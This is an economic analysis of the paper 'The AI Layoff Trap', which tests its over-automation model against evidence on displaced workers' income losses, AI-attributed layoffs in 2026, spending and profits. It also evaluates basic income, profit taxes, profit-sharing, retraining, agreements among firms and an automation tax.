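| AI cost per task | Workers laid off | Change in profit per firm since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0 |
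| 0.80 | 15% | −3.4 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −4.5 |
| 0.50 | 45% | −3.4 |
| 0.35 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 75% | +5.6 |

Profits fall the most, by about 5%, when AI is moderately cheaper than people, and they recover as AI gets even cheaper. When AI costs 0.20, three-quarters of the workers have lost their jobs and profits are 6% higher than at the start, but the over-automation gap is still 30 points. Falling profits would therefore give the theory some support, but a rise in profits would be very weak evidence against it.

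The three industries are also an odd choice. Call centres sell mainly to other businesses, and a support agent buys almost nothing from them. If the sector spending share λ were 1% instead of 50%, the gap in the example would shrink from 30 points to 0.6. Supermarkets and landlords would lose the agents' spending instead. Shops and restaurants near large layoffs would be a better place to look for lost spending, although weak sales there wouldn't show that the call centres had automated too much.

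### How much income displaced workers recover

The size of the effect depends heavily on the income replacement rate η, which is 0.30 in the running example. Falk and Tsoukalas cite *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, as evidence that the rate is below 1. They don't quote the 1993 paper's figures, which suggest a rate well above 0.30.

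Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to compare workers who kept their jobs with workers who left sharply shrinking firms after at least six years there. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall before the layoff, dropped steeply when it came and only partly recovered. In the long term, they lost an average of about 25% of their annual earnings. Losses were large even for those who found new jobs in similar firms, so long unemployment cannot be the whole explanation.

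A 25% loss means an income replacement rate of 0.75. The true average rate for all displaced workers could be higher, since people with long service usually have more to lose. It could also be lower, because the study left out anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings.

Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek repeated the study with Connecticut data in 2010 and found earnings losses of about a third at first and 12 to 15% after six years. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to add up men's losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting future earnings at 5% a year. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If their earnings would otherwise have stayed flat, these losses are about 11% and 22% of what the men would have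 earned over the period, discounted at the same rate.

Putting these rates into the running example, with everything else unchanged, gives much smaller gaps:

| Evidence | Income replacement rate (η) | Gap, in points | Profit lost by all seven firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.30 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Pennsylvania, long-term | 0.75 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Mass layoffs when unemployment is high | 0.78 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
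| Connecticut, after six years | 0.85 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Mass layoffs when unemployment is low | 0.89 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

All these rates are below 1, which supports Falk and Tsoukalas's view that firms are more likely to automate too much than too little. But the study they rely on for that point also implies a gap about a third as wide as in the example, and a loss of profit about an eighth as large. A rate of 0.30 is closer to the rate for someone who finds no work. A person unemployed for a year, with benefits worth half the old wage for the first six months, recovers 25% of the lost pay.

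A higher rate also makes profit erosion harder to test for. With η at 0.75, profit falls by at most 0.6%, whatever the price of AI, and a fall that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales and costs.

The strongest reason to expect a lower rate is Davis and von Wachter's finding that losses double when unemployment is high. Mass layoffs would raise unemployment, so later waves of displaced workers would recover less than earlier ones. *The Capability Transfer* adds this congestion to the model. The rate also varies by country. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared seven European countries in 2023 and found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost three times as much as those in Denmark and Sweden, mostly because fewer of them found another job.

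None of these studies is about people who lost their jobs to AI. Falk and Tsoukalas write that there is little evidence so far that AI layoffs will turn out differently from earlier ones. Such evidence takes years to collect, and the layoffs of early 2026 are less than a year old. AI could lower the rate if it made the same skill less valuable to every possible employer at once. But Pennsylvania's steelworkers had that problem too, since their whole industry was in decline.

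The model also assumes that spending falls in proportion to income. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel tested this in a 2019 study of American bank records. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when people began receiving unemployment benefits and by about another 12% when the benefits ran out. Households thus limit their spending cuts at first and make larger ones if the lower income lasts. After a single wave of layoffs, the drop in sales would be smaller than the model implies for several months and then catch up.

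### How many layoffs are due to AI

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Falk and Tsoukalas cite the case in their introduction as a sign that firms are already racing to automate.

For a wider count they rely on the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, published the totals through November, and International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) reported how many of the announcements cited AI:

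| Announced US job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Citing AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Share citing AI | 5% | 21% |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |

Job cuts that employers attribute to AI have risen by 160% in a year, while all other cuts have halved. But the 2025 total was unusually high. Government employers announced 92% fewer cuts in 2026, which accounts for more than half of the overall fall. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, the most of any industry and 16% more than a year earlier.

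The March version of "The AI Layoff Trap" said that AI drove more than half of over 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025. The June version says that employers cited AI in roughly 55,000 of more than a million cuts announced that year, or about 5%. Both statements probably rest on the same 55,000. That number covers every industry, so comparing it with technology layoffs alone greatly overstates AI's share. The June wording is also better because it says that employers "cited" AI, and the count shows only the reasons employers gave.

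#### AI as an excuse

An employer that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient, because investors like that explanation better than falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour-market data did not support employers' claims. In the same article, Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast advised that a company's plan should name the work that AI changes. That would be a reasonable way to separate real cases from excuses, because a company that is short of money will find it harder to name a task than one that has automated its invoices.

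The monthly figures are another reason for doubt. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November. AI's capabilities did not grow sixteenfold in a month, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large companies make their announcements. Some announcements also cover cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) attributed the plan to automation, which in a factory or warehouse may involve little of the kind of AI Block described. Even in November, market and economic conditions were the most common reason for cuts, at 33%, with AI at 28%.

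The count can also be too low. It leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, and an employer worried about its reputation may not mention AI.

A worker laid off because of weak sales spends less, just like one replaced by software, so other firms lose sales even if her employer falsely blames AI. But that employer has not used AI to cut its costs or joined an automation race. If such excuses are common, the figures overstate how many firms are behaving as the model predicts. The figures could also make weak demand look like a result of the layoffs when it was the cause.

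#### Too few layoffs to affect spending

Even if all 142,393 cuts were real and due to AI, the effect on national spending would be tiny. If each person had earned $100,000 and recovered only 30% of it, their combined loss would be about $10 billion a year. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), American households saved about $1 trillion at an annual rate, or 4.1% of their after-tax income. That income was therefore about $24 trillion, and the loss would be 0.04% of it. In October alone, after-tax income rose by $200.5 billion at an annual rate, about 20 times the loss.

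Layoffs of this kind would lower household spending by 1% only if more than 3 million people lost their jobs and cut their spending by the full amount of their lost income. If they recovered 75% of their pay, as in Pennsylvania, it would take more than 9 million. These estimates exclude any knock-on layoffs and any spending by owners and AI suppliers. National figures for 2026 therefore cannot show whether the demand externality exists, and signs of strain among consumers need another explanation.

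### Young workers and everyone else

Much of AI's effect on employment may come from companies hiring fewer people. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University that first appeared in August 2025. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll processor, to compare occupations more exposed to AI, such as software development, with less exposed ones, such as nursing. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little. The drop in employment was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself and hardly appeared where it mainly assists people.

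The researchers calculated the 13% after allowing for changes that affected all of a firm's workers equally, so a company that shrank evenly would not produce this result. But a hiring freeze hits the youngest workers hardest, and technology companies cut back on hiring after 2022, when interest rates rose. The 13% may still include some of that effect.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) cited the Stanford group's August 2026 update when he warned of difficult problems in "certain pockets of the labor market". Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and had been a junior economist there in the 1990s. He thinks AI could now do 95% of that first job, which consisted of short analyses, memos and drafts, but not the chairman's job of meetings, briefings and testimony to Congress. He adds that similar people at the National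 Economic Council, another White House office, would be much safer because they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. Measures of exposure that treat everyone in an occupation alike miss such differences.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported a more reassuring analysis by Peter McCrory, chief economist of the AI company Anthropic. McCrory wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment had not risen among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. He also found no occupation in which Claude handled every task. McCrory has an interest in this conclusion because his employer sells the technology, but it also contradicts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who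 said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years.

McCrory and the Stanford group can both be right. He looked at unemployment among workers of all ages, while they found a decline in employment among a small group of young workers. Official statistics also classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If she is waiting tables or has gone back to university, she doesn't count as unemployed at all.

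Fewer entry-level jobs would reduce consumer spending, as in the model, because people who aren't hired have less to spend. But young workers earn relatively little, so spending would fall less than if the same number of experienced workers lost their jobs.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, studied 784 occupations, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The group estimates that about 40% of labour income comes from jobs in which AI could do at least half of the work. AI could do 90 to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of jobs, and all of it in only about 1%. Employment in the jobs AI could do entirely fell by 0.75% between 2021 and 2024, which the magazine calls a sharp fall. If there are about 1.6 million such jobs, that is a loss of only 12,000. Employment in jobs where AI could do 90 to 99%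 of the work still grew, but more slowly.

Falk and Tsoukalas cite a higher figure from another study, which found that about 80% of American workers have jobs exposed to AI. That study counted any job with at least 10% of its tasks exposed, so the two estimates don't conflict. Neither is a forecast of job losses. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton group, notes that exposed jobs might instead become more productive. His group expects AI to raise output by only 1.5% by 2035, a modest gain by historical standards. It based that forecast on how fast people adopted earlier technologies such as the internet, and its employment data end in 2024, well before the cuts at Block.

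The latest figures for the labour market as a whole are mixed. In October, employers added 165,000 jobs and the unemployment rate was 4.1%, according to Blake's *List of companies laying off employees in December* (2026). In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), yet unemployment fell to 4%. The job and unemployment figures come from different surveys, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to 181,000, the lowest since 1969.

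Slow job growth and few claims for unemployment benefits suggest that companies are hiring cautiously but rarely laying people off. This is consistent with the Stanford findings but not with mass layoffs.

### Spending and saving

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment, consumer spending and government spending all increased. Combined consumer spending and private fixed investment, a good measure of underlying private demand, grew at a rate of 5.8%.

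Consumer spending was weaker at the start of the fourth quarter. It rose by 0.3% in October, but prices rose as much, so people bought no more than in September. Real after-tax income rose by 0.5% that month, so a general loss of income cannot explain why spending stalled. One flat month is also weak evidence. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, judged that demand seemed to be keeping its momentum, but noted a forecast that growth would slow to 2.9%.

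Prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, whereas a nationwide shortage of customers would normally slow inflation. Other causes of inflation, such as expensive energy, could hide a small loss of demand. But because inflation is high, the Federal Reserve is trying to restrain spending rather than holding interest rates near zero, when lost spending would do the most harm.

Both signs of strain that Falk and Tsoukalas cite from early 2026 can be explained without layoffs. Business investment can overtake consumer spending as the largest contributor to growth even while consumers spend more, because each contribution depends on the category's growth rate as well as its size. Suppose consumer spending is 68% of the economy and grows by 1%, while business investment is 14% and grows by 8%. Consumer spending then adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth, and investment adds about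 1.1.

The other sign, March's saving rate of 3.6%, was the lowest since late 2022. Displaced workers living off their savings would lower the rate, but so would households spending more because their shares have gone up or because prices have risen. The layoffs were also far too few to affect the rate much. If everyone affected by the 142,393 announced cuts had kept up their old spending entirely out of savings, the saving rate would have fallen by 0.04 percentage points. The actual rate had risen to 4.1% by October, although employers had continued to cite AI for new cuts.

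The theory doesn't clearly predict even the direction of the change, because the owners who gain from automation save more. The two indicators are consistent with the model but aren't evidence for it.

### Profits

Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) put them 23% higher than a year earlier, while the economy grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. These figures imply that profits rose from about 11.5% of GDP to 13.4% in one year.

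This fits one premise of the argument, that income is shifting towards owners, who spend less of it than workers do. It doesn't show that automation caused the shift, because profits can also grow faster than wages when companies raise prices or demand is strong. A single year's change also may not last.

There is no sign of profit erosion, but total profits are a poor measure of it because they include the companies that sell AI and the equipment it runs on. In the model, these suppliers are outside the sector, and the firms that might lose are those that buy AI to replace staff. Smetters, citing Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in the *Knowledge at Wharton* article that earnings expectations for the S&P 500 share index had hardly changed, apart from those for seven large technology companies.

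If AI were sharply raising profits at the companies that use it, investors would probably forecast higher earnings for the other 493. They did not. AI may still have been saving these companies little money, or competition may have led them to pass the savings on to customers. Lost consumer demand could also explain the forecasts, but it is the least likely explanation because there were so few layoffs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much each firm had automated, what it charged and where its customers earned their incomes.

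## Why basic income, profit taxes, profit-sharing, retraining and agreements fall short in the model

A firm in the running example stops automating at 65% of its tasks. Automating the next task would save 0.70, but it would also reduce the firm's own sales by 0.05 and cost 0.65 to integrate, so it would add nothing to profit. A policy slows the race only if it changes one of these amounts or adds another that depends on how many tasks the firm automates. Giving each firm 10, or taking 10 away, makes no difference because the amount is the same wherever the firm stops.

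Falk and Tsoukalas apply this rule to five popular policies before they turn to the automation tax. The table puts each policy into the running example and adds their verdict on whether it fixes the problem:

| Policy | Firms automate | Cooperative optimum | Gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 | |
| Basic income of 0.20 per worker | 65% | 35% | 30 | No |
| 40% tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 | No |
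| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 | Partially |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.30 to 0.80 | 69% | 60% | 9 | Partially |
| Four of the seven firms hold back together | 56% on average | 35% | 21 | No |

The verdicts are rough. "Partially" covers both a policy that barely narrows the gap and one that closes most of it. The agreement gets a "No", although it does more than profit-sharing, because Falk and Tsoukalas don't expect it to last.

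### Universal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Suppose the government pays 0.20 to each of the sector's 700 current and former workers. They spend half of it in the sector, so autonomous demand (A) rises by 70 and each firm takes in another 10. If its rivals automate 65% of their tasks, a firm now earns 104.5 by also automating 65% and 100 by automating only 35%. Automating more still earns it an extra 4.5, the same as before the payment.

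The payment doesn't reduce the demand loss per task either. A worker with a job now has 1.20 and a displaced worker has 0.50, so a layoff still takes away 0.70 of income and 0.35 of sales.

Falk and Tsoukalas apply this verdict only to an unconditional payment from general revenue. They warn against extending it to every form of basic income, but their abstract omits this warning. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, disputed the verdict in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, although he called the paper's core idea good.

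If only displaced workers receive the money, however, the same 0.20 raises the income replacement rate from 0.30 to 0.50 and narrows the gap to 21 points. Targeting also costs less, 93 instead of 140, because workers who keep their jobs get nothing. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted measures for a different reason, that AI will affect some workers much more than others.

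The effect of a basic income also depends on who pays for it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes this point about inequality, since an equal payment to everyone leaves the variance of incomes unchanged and the effect depends on the taxes that fund it. The same is true in the layoff model. Suppose a 20% tax on labour income funds the basic income. After tax, a worker earns 0.80 before a layoff and 0.24 after it, so she loses 0.56 instead of 0.70, and the gap narrows to 24 points. The gap narrows because of the tax, not the payment, and only if the government keeps the payment constant when layoffs reduce its revenue. If it cuts the payment to balance its budget, workers as a group lose as much as before.

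Basic income could make the problem slightly worse. The extra demand raises profits, which attracts new firms, and these widen the gap. In the running example with an entry cost of 90, a basic income of 0.40 would add 140 to demand and bring in an eighth firm, widening the gap from 30 points to 30.6. Anything else that brought in more customers, such as population growth, would have the same effect, so this is hardly an argument against basic income.

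Basic income has a similar side effect even without new firms if AI produces more than a person does, because the extra demand makes market share more valuable. With AI that produces 10% more per task, a basic income of 0.40 would raise the automation rate from 78.2% to 79.7%. Basic income therefore leaves the race exactly unchanged only in the baseline model.

### Taxing profits

A proportional profit tax takes the same share of a firm's profit at every automation rate. In the example, a firm whose rivals automate 65% of their tasks earns 94.5 before tax if it does the same and 90.0 if it automates only 35%. After a 40% tax, it keeps 56.7 or 54.0. The tax reduces the gain from automating more from 4.5 to 2.7, but 65% is still the best choice. The firm now maximises (1 − t)π instead of π, where t is the tax rate and π is profit before tax, and multiplying profit by a positive constant doesn't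 change which automation rate maximises it.

A profit tax leaves how much a firm automates unchanged only if the firm can deduct every cost of automation in full. If it could not deduct integration costs, the 40% tax would reduce the gain from each task but not the cost of integrating it, and the firm would stop at 39%. The tax would then work partly as a tax on automation. Conversely, a tax credit for buying AI systems would encourage firms to automate more.

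Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that the government spends the revenue across the whole economy, so it reaches the sector only as part of autonomous demand. They make an exception for revenue that goes straight to workers who spend part of it in the sector. Workers would spend half of the revenue from a 40% tax there, which has the same effect as owners spending 20% of their profit in the sector and narrows the gap by only one point, to 29.

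*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a stronger combination. Large firms with substantial income from AI would pay a surcharge, which would fund a refundable tax credit for workers. The credit would be larger for people with little wealth in occupations or industries exposed to AI, and could also depend on local job losses. In that paper's model, the surcharge directly affects a firm's decision to automate, unlike an ordinary profit tax. The credit would have some of the same effect as a higher income replacement rate, as long as it reached people who had lost their jobs.

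### Sharing profits with workers

Employers can give workers part of the profit through shares or bonuses, and a law could require them to. If workers receive a fraction ε (epsilon) of all profits, Proposition 3 gives the automation rate that firms choose as

α = (s − ℓ/N_ε)/k, where N_ε = N − λε(N − 1)

The optimum remains at 35%, and N_ε is again an effective number of competitors. The gap is 29 points if workers receive half of the profits (N_ε = 5.5) and 26 points if they receive all of them (N_ε = 4). Even then, half of each dollar leaves the sector, because workers spend only half of their income there. Owners who kept their profits but spent half of them in the sector would narrow the gap just as much.

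According to Corollary 3, no firm would voluntarily share profits to support demand. When a firm gives its workers a dollar, they spend 50 cents of it in the sector. The firm gets back a seventh of that, about 7 cents, as revenue, and its rivals get the rest. Many real companies share profits anyway, to attract staff or motivate them to work harder. The corollary leaves out these motives, so it shows only that concern about demand won't lead firms to share profits, not that profit-sharing needs a legal mandate.

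Falk and Tsoukalas count co-determination, which gives employees seats on the company's board, as another way to share profits, but its main effect is to give workers a say in decisions such as how much to automate. In the model, owners alone choose the automation rate to maximise the profit they keep. Board members elected by the staff would also consider the wages their colleagues stand to lose. In the running example, a firm that gave its workers' income the same weight as its profit would not automate at all, because each layoff costs the worker 0.70 and gains the firm less. Proposition 3 covers only the sharing of profits, so it does not show how giving workers a say would affect automation.

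### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining enters the model through the income replacement rate, η. If it raised η from 0.30 to 0.80, the demand loss per task would fall from 0.35 to 0.10 and the gap from 30 points to about 9. The lost profit that Falk and Tsoukalas set out to correct would fall by more than nine-tenths, from 31.5 to 2.6, and workers' income would be 604 instead of 381.5.

As with better new jobs, the gap would narrow because the optimal share of automated tasks rises, here to 60%. Firms would automate 69% of their tasks, slightly more than before, so anyone who judged the programme by the number of layoffs would conclude that it had failed.

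The model doesn't show whether retraining works or include its cost. Some of the best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman estimated the programme's effect using differences in how lenient officials were when they handled applications. Workers who got help because of a lenient official earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, but by the end of the decade their annual earnings were no longer higher.

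A national experiment with federal programmes for adults and laid-off workers had less encouraging results. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues reported in 2017 that people offered money for training earned no more after 30 months than those who received only advice and help with their job search. Smaller programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for particular industries have done better, raising earnings by roughly an eighth to a third in randomised trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed in 2022. However, most participants were low-paid workers trying to move up, not experienced employees whose old skills had lost their value.

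*Wage insurance* pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half of the difference for up to two years, subject to a cap. In 2024 Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age cutoff. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, and the programme paid for itself. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most training schemes. Falk and Tsoukalas raise the concern that income support may weaken people's incentive to retrain or change jobs. Wage insurance reduces that concern because it pays only those who go back to work.

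If displaced workers recovered 75% of their pay, as in the Pennsylvania study, insurance covering half of the remaining loss would raise η to 0.875 and cut the gap from about 11 points to 5. The gap would widen again when the payments stopped after two years, unless workers' own earnings had grown. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution, describes a scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts and estimates its cost, but a proposal can't show how much income people would recover.

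All these programmes operated in economies where most people had jobs. A retrained bookkeeper may take a vacancy that somebody else would have filled, which helps her without raising the average. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found signs of this in a large French experiment published in 2013. Job-search help benefited the young graduates who received it partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. Mass layoffs would make jobs scarce, so retraining would probably raise η least during the layoffs it was needed for.

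### Agreements among firms

The seven firms would each earn 4.5 more if they all held automation to 35%, so they have a reason to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle externalities by private bargaining if their rights are clear and negotiation is cheap. Proposition 4 examines what happens if only some of the firms, M of the N, agree to maximise their combined profit. Each member then takes account of the sales it costs the other members and automates

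α = (s − Mℓ/N)/k

If four firms join an agreement to limit automation, each automates 50% of its tasks, while the three outsiders continue at 65%. Each member earns 1.1 more than in the automation race, and each outsider earns 3.0 more. The outsiders gain more because they benefit from the members' restraint without giving up any savings.

A member that secretly went back to 65% would gain another 1.1. Even if it left openly and the other three members raised their rates to 55% in response, it would still earn 0.4 more than inside the group. With only three members, no member gains by leaving, and none of the four outsiders gains by joining. Binding contracts would therefore not be enough if firms could choose not to sign. A contract that took effect only if all seven firms signed would work better, because a firm that refused would bring back the automation race and give up the 4.5.

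Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a binding agreement among all the firms would close the gap, but give four reasons why it won't happen:

- Each firm profits from breaking the agreement, whether or not the others keep it.
- The harm is spread thinly. One automated task costs each rival 0.05, too little for any of them to start negotiations over it.
- Firms can't observe how much their rivals have automated, so they can't enforce a contract about it.
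- Automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a firm that breaks the agreement doesn't undo the damage.

These are good reasons to expect failure in an industry with thousands of firms, but they are weaker for just seven firms, which could negotiate directly.

#### Repeated dealings

The first reason applies to firms that choose only once. Suppose instead that the seven firms choose every year, can see one another's automation rates, and automate 35% of their tasks as long as the others do. A firm that breaks this agreement gains 4.5 that year. From the next year on, all seven automate 65%, and the firm earns 4.5 a year less than under the agreement. Breaking the agreement is profitable only if the firm values a dollar of next year's profit at less than 50 cents today, which few healthy companies do.

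The one-year gain equals the yearly loss whatever the number of firms, as long as both automation rates are below 100%. The threat is also credible, because 65% is each firm's most profitable rate once the agreement has collapsed. Punishment can't undo a violation, but this matters less than Falk and Tsoukalas suggest, because the prospect of later losses deters firms from violating the agreement. Irreversible automation causes a different problem, because the firms could not easily return to 35% if a false alarm set off the race.

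Firms that can see only their own sales are likely to miss violations and raise false alarms. When one rival raises its automation from 35% to 65%, another firm's revenue falls by 1.5 out of 181, less than 1%, which it could easily mistake for a slow month. The firms would need to see one another's AI purchases and payrolls. AI bills alone would not be enough, because a system that helps an accountant may cost as much as one that replaces her. Falk and Tsoukalas expect procurement records to make automation easier for a tax authority to measure. If the firms agreed to open their books, an independent auditor hired by the industry could use the same records, so automation need not be as hidden as the model assumes.

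The law may be the larger obstacle. It is doubtful that firms could lawfully adopt a joint cap on automation, although Falk and Tsoukalas describe it as lawful, unlike a joint effort to hold down wages. In the example, the cap would raise the price customers pay from 1.70 to 1.81, and competition authorities have objected to agreements of this kind before. In 1969 the American government sued the country's largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. A cap would probably need official permission. It would also have to remain effective as new competitors entered without joining and AI prices kept changing the best rate.

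#### Severance pay

Workers might also bargain with their own employer. If they win a severance payment of 0.20 for each automated task, the firm's saving falls to 0.50. The demand loss per task falls to 0.25 because displaced workers spend half of the payment in the sector. Firms then automate 46% of their tasks, and the gap is still 21 points by Falk and Tsoukalas's formula.

"The AI Layoff Trap" explains that the remaining harm falls on people who have no part in the bargaining. When one firm automates, the owners of the other six lose sales, but no one represents them in the negotiations. Those firms' employees keep their jobs and wages, so they have no claim to make, and the automating firm's workers negotiate over their own losses.

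This explains why bargaining would not arrive at the right payment, but the formula understates the effect of severance. It counts severance as a cost to firms when calculating the best rate for them as a group, which lowers that rate to 25%. But severance only moves money from owners to workers and uses up no resources. Falk and Tsoukalas leave the automation tax out of the optimum for that reason. If they did the same with severance, the optimum would be 45% and the gap about one percentage point. A payment of 0.21 would close the gap.

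Unlike publicly funded retraining, severance changes a firm's decision to automate, because the firm pays it for each task it automates. Mandatory severance would work much like an automation tax whose revenue goes directly to the people laid off. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) suggests letting firms avoid such a tax by sharing their gains, for example through a "Displacement Dividend" for displaced workers.

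### What the verdicts leave out

In the university's statement on Business Wire, Tsoukalas said that five of the six policies fail, but that efforts to deal with the aftermath of layoffs are "all necessary". These remarks are compatible because the policies fail only at closing the over-automation gap. Falk and Tsoukalas hold everything else fixed and acknowledge that a full assessment would include other costs and benefits.

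Those other benefits can be large. If all seven firms kept to the cooperative optimum, the sector's workers would have an income of 528.5, compared with 381.5 in the race. A basic income of 0.20 would raise their income to 521.5 without closing any of the gap. Sharing a fifth of profits would raise it to about 531 and narrow the gap by only half a point. Owners or taxpayers would have to provide this money, whereas closing the gap would benefit owners too. But a reader who cares mainly about poverty would have little reason to prefer the policy that closes the gap.

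Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* sorts policies for AI's effects on work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Basic income and wage insurance are most naturally buffers, but Falk and Tsoukalas test whether they work as brakes. The case for a buffer holds even without the demand externality. People can't buy private insurance against their occupation losing value, and they would want protection even if other customers replaced every dollar they stopped spending. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses is no reason to delay helping workers.

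Falk and Tsoukalas reverse their ranking for the post-labor limit, where AI does nearly all the work and there is no excess automation for an automation tax to correct. They then favor a profit tax, which doesn't distort any decision, and recommend using it to pay for a basic income. In the running example with an integration cost of 0.35, the firms automate everything and earn a combined profit of 772.5, while the sector's former workers have an income of 210. A 40% profit tax would raise 309. Paying that to the workers would bring their income to 519, and they would spend about half of the 309 on the seven firms' goods.

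## The automation tax: its rate, its collection and the case against it

A firm in the running example that has automated 35 of its 100 tasks gains about 0.30 by automating the next one. It saves 0.70, spends 0.35 on integration and loses 0.05 in sales. Its six rivals lose 0.30 between them. If the government charges 0.30 for each automated task, the firm no longer gains from the next one and stops at 35%, the most profitable rate for all seven firms together.

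With a tax of τ (tau) per automated task, a firm chooses

α = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k = (0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05)/1 = 0.35

and the right tax equals the part of the demand loss that falls on rivals:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × (6/7) = 0.30

The automation tax appears in the first part of Proposition 5 in *The AI Layoff Trap*. It is 30% of the wage, which raises what a firm pays to have AI do a task from 30% of the wage to 60%. The tax doesn't depend on the price of AI. If AI cost only 10% of the wage, the tax would be the same, and firms would automate 55% of their tasks, which is the optimum at that price.

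### Setting the rate

For a worker who earned $1,000 a week, the charge would be $300 a week, or $15,600 a year. The model covers only one period, so it doesn't specify whether a firm pays once or for as long as AI does the work. The charge should continue for as long as the worker's income is lower, because the lost spending does too. A firm that paid $15,600 once for a system it used for ten years would pay only about 3% of the wage per year and automate 62% of its tasks instead of 65%.

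Falk and Tsoukalas write that in a sector with many firms, the government needs only three sector-level figures to set the rate: the wage, the income replacement rate and the share of their income that workers spend in the sector. But that share depends on how the sector is defined. If a call-centre agent spends 1% of her income on call centres, the formula gives a tax of 0.006. If the sector is all consumer goods and she spends all her income on them, the formula gives 0.60, although her lost income is the same. The formula also gives 0.30 in a frictionless economy, where Falk and Tsoukalas see no case for a tax.

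If AI produces 10% more per task than a person, firms also automate to take market share from one another, and the tax has to be about 0.45 to hold automation to 35%. A government probably should not charge the additional 0.15, because it only protects firms from lower prices.

### Using the revenue

At 35% automation, the tax raises 10.5 from each firm, or 73.5 in total. If the firms get none of this back, each earns 88.5, compared with 94.5 in the automation race and 92.9 if nobody had automated, so the tax alone makes owners poorer. Proposition 5 shows that firms reach the cooperative profit of 99.0 only if the government returns the money as a lump sum that doesn't depend on how much each firm automates.

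This condition is easy to violate. If the government divided the actual revenue equally among the seven firms, each would get back a seventh of its own payments. That would reduce the effective tax to 0.26, and firms would automate 39% of their tasks. Raising the tax to 0.35 would correct this.

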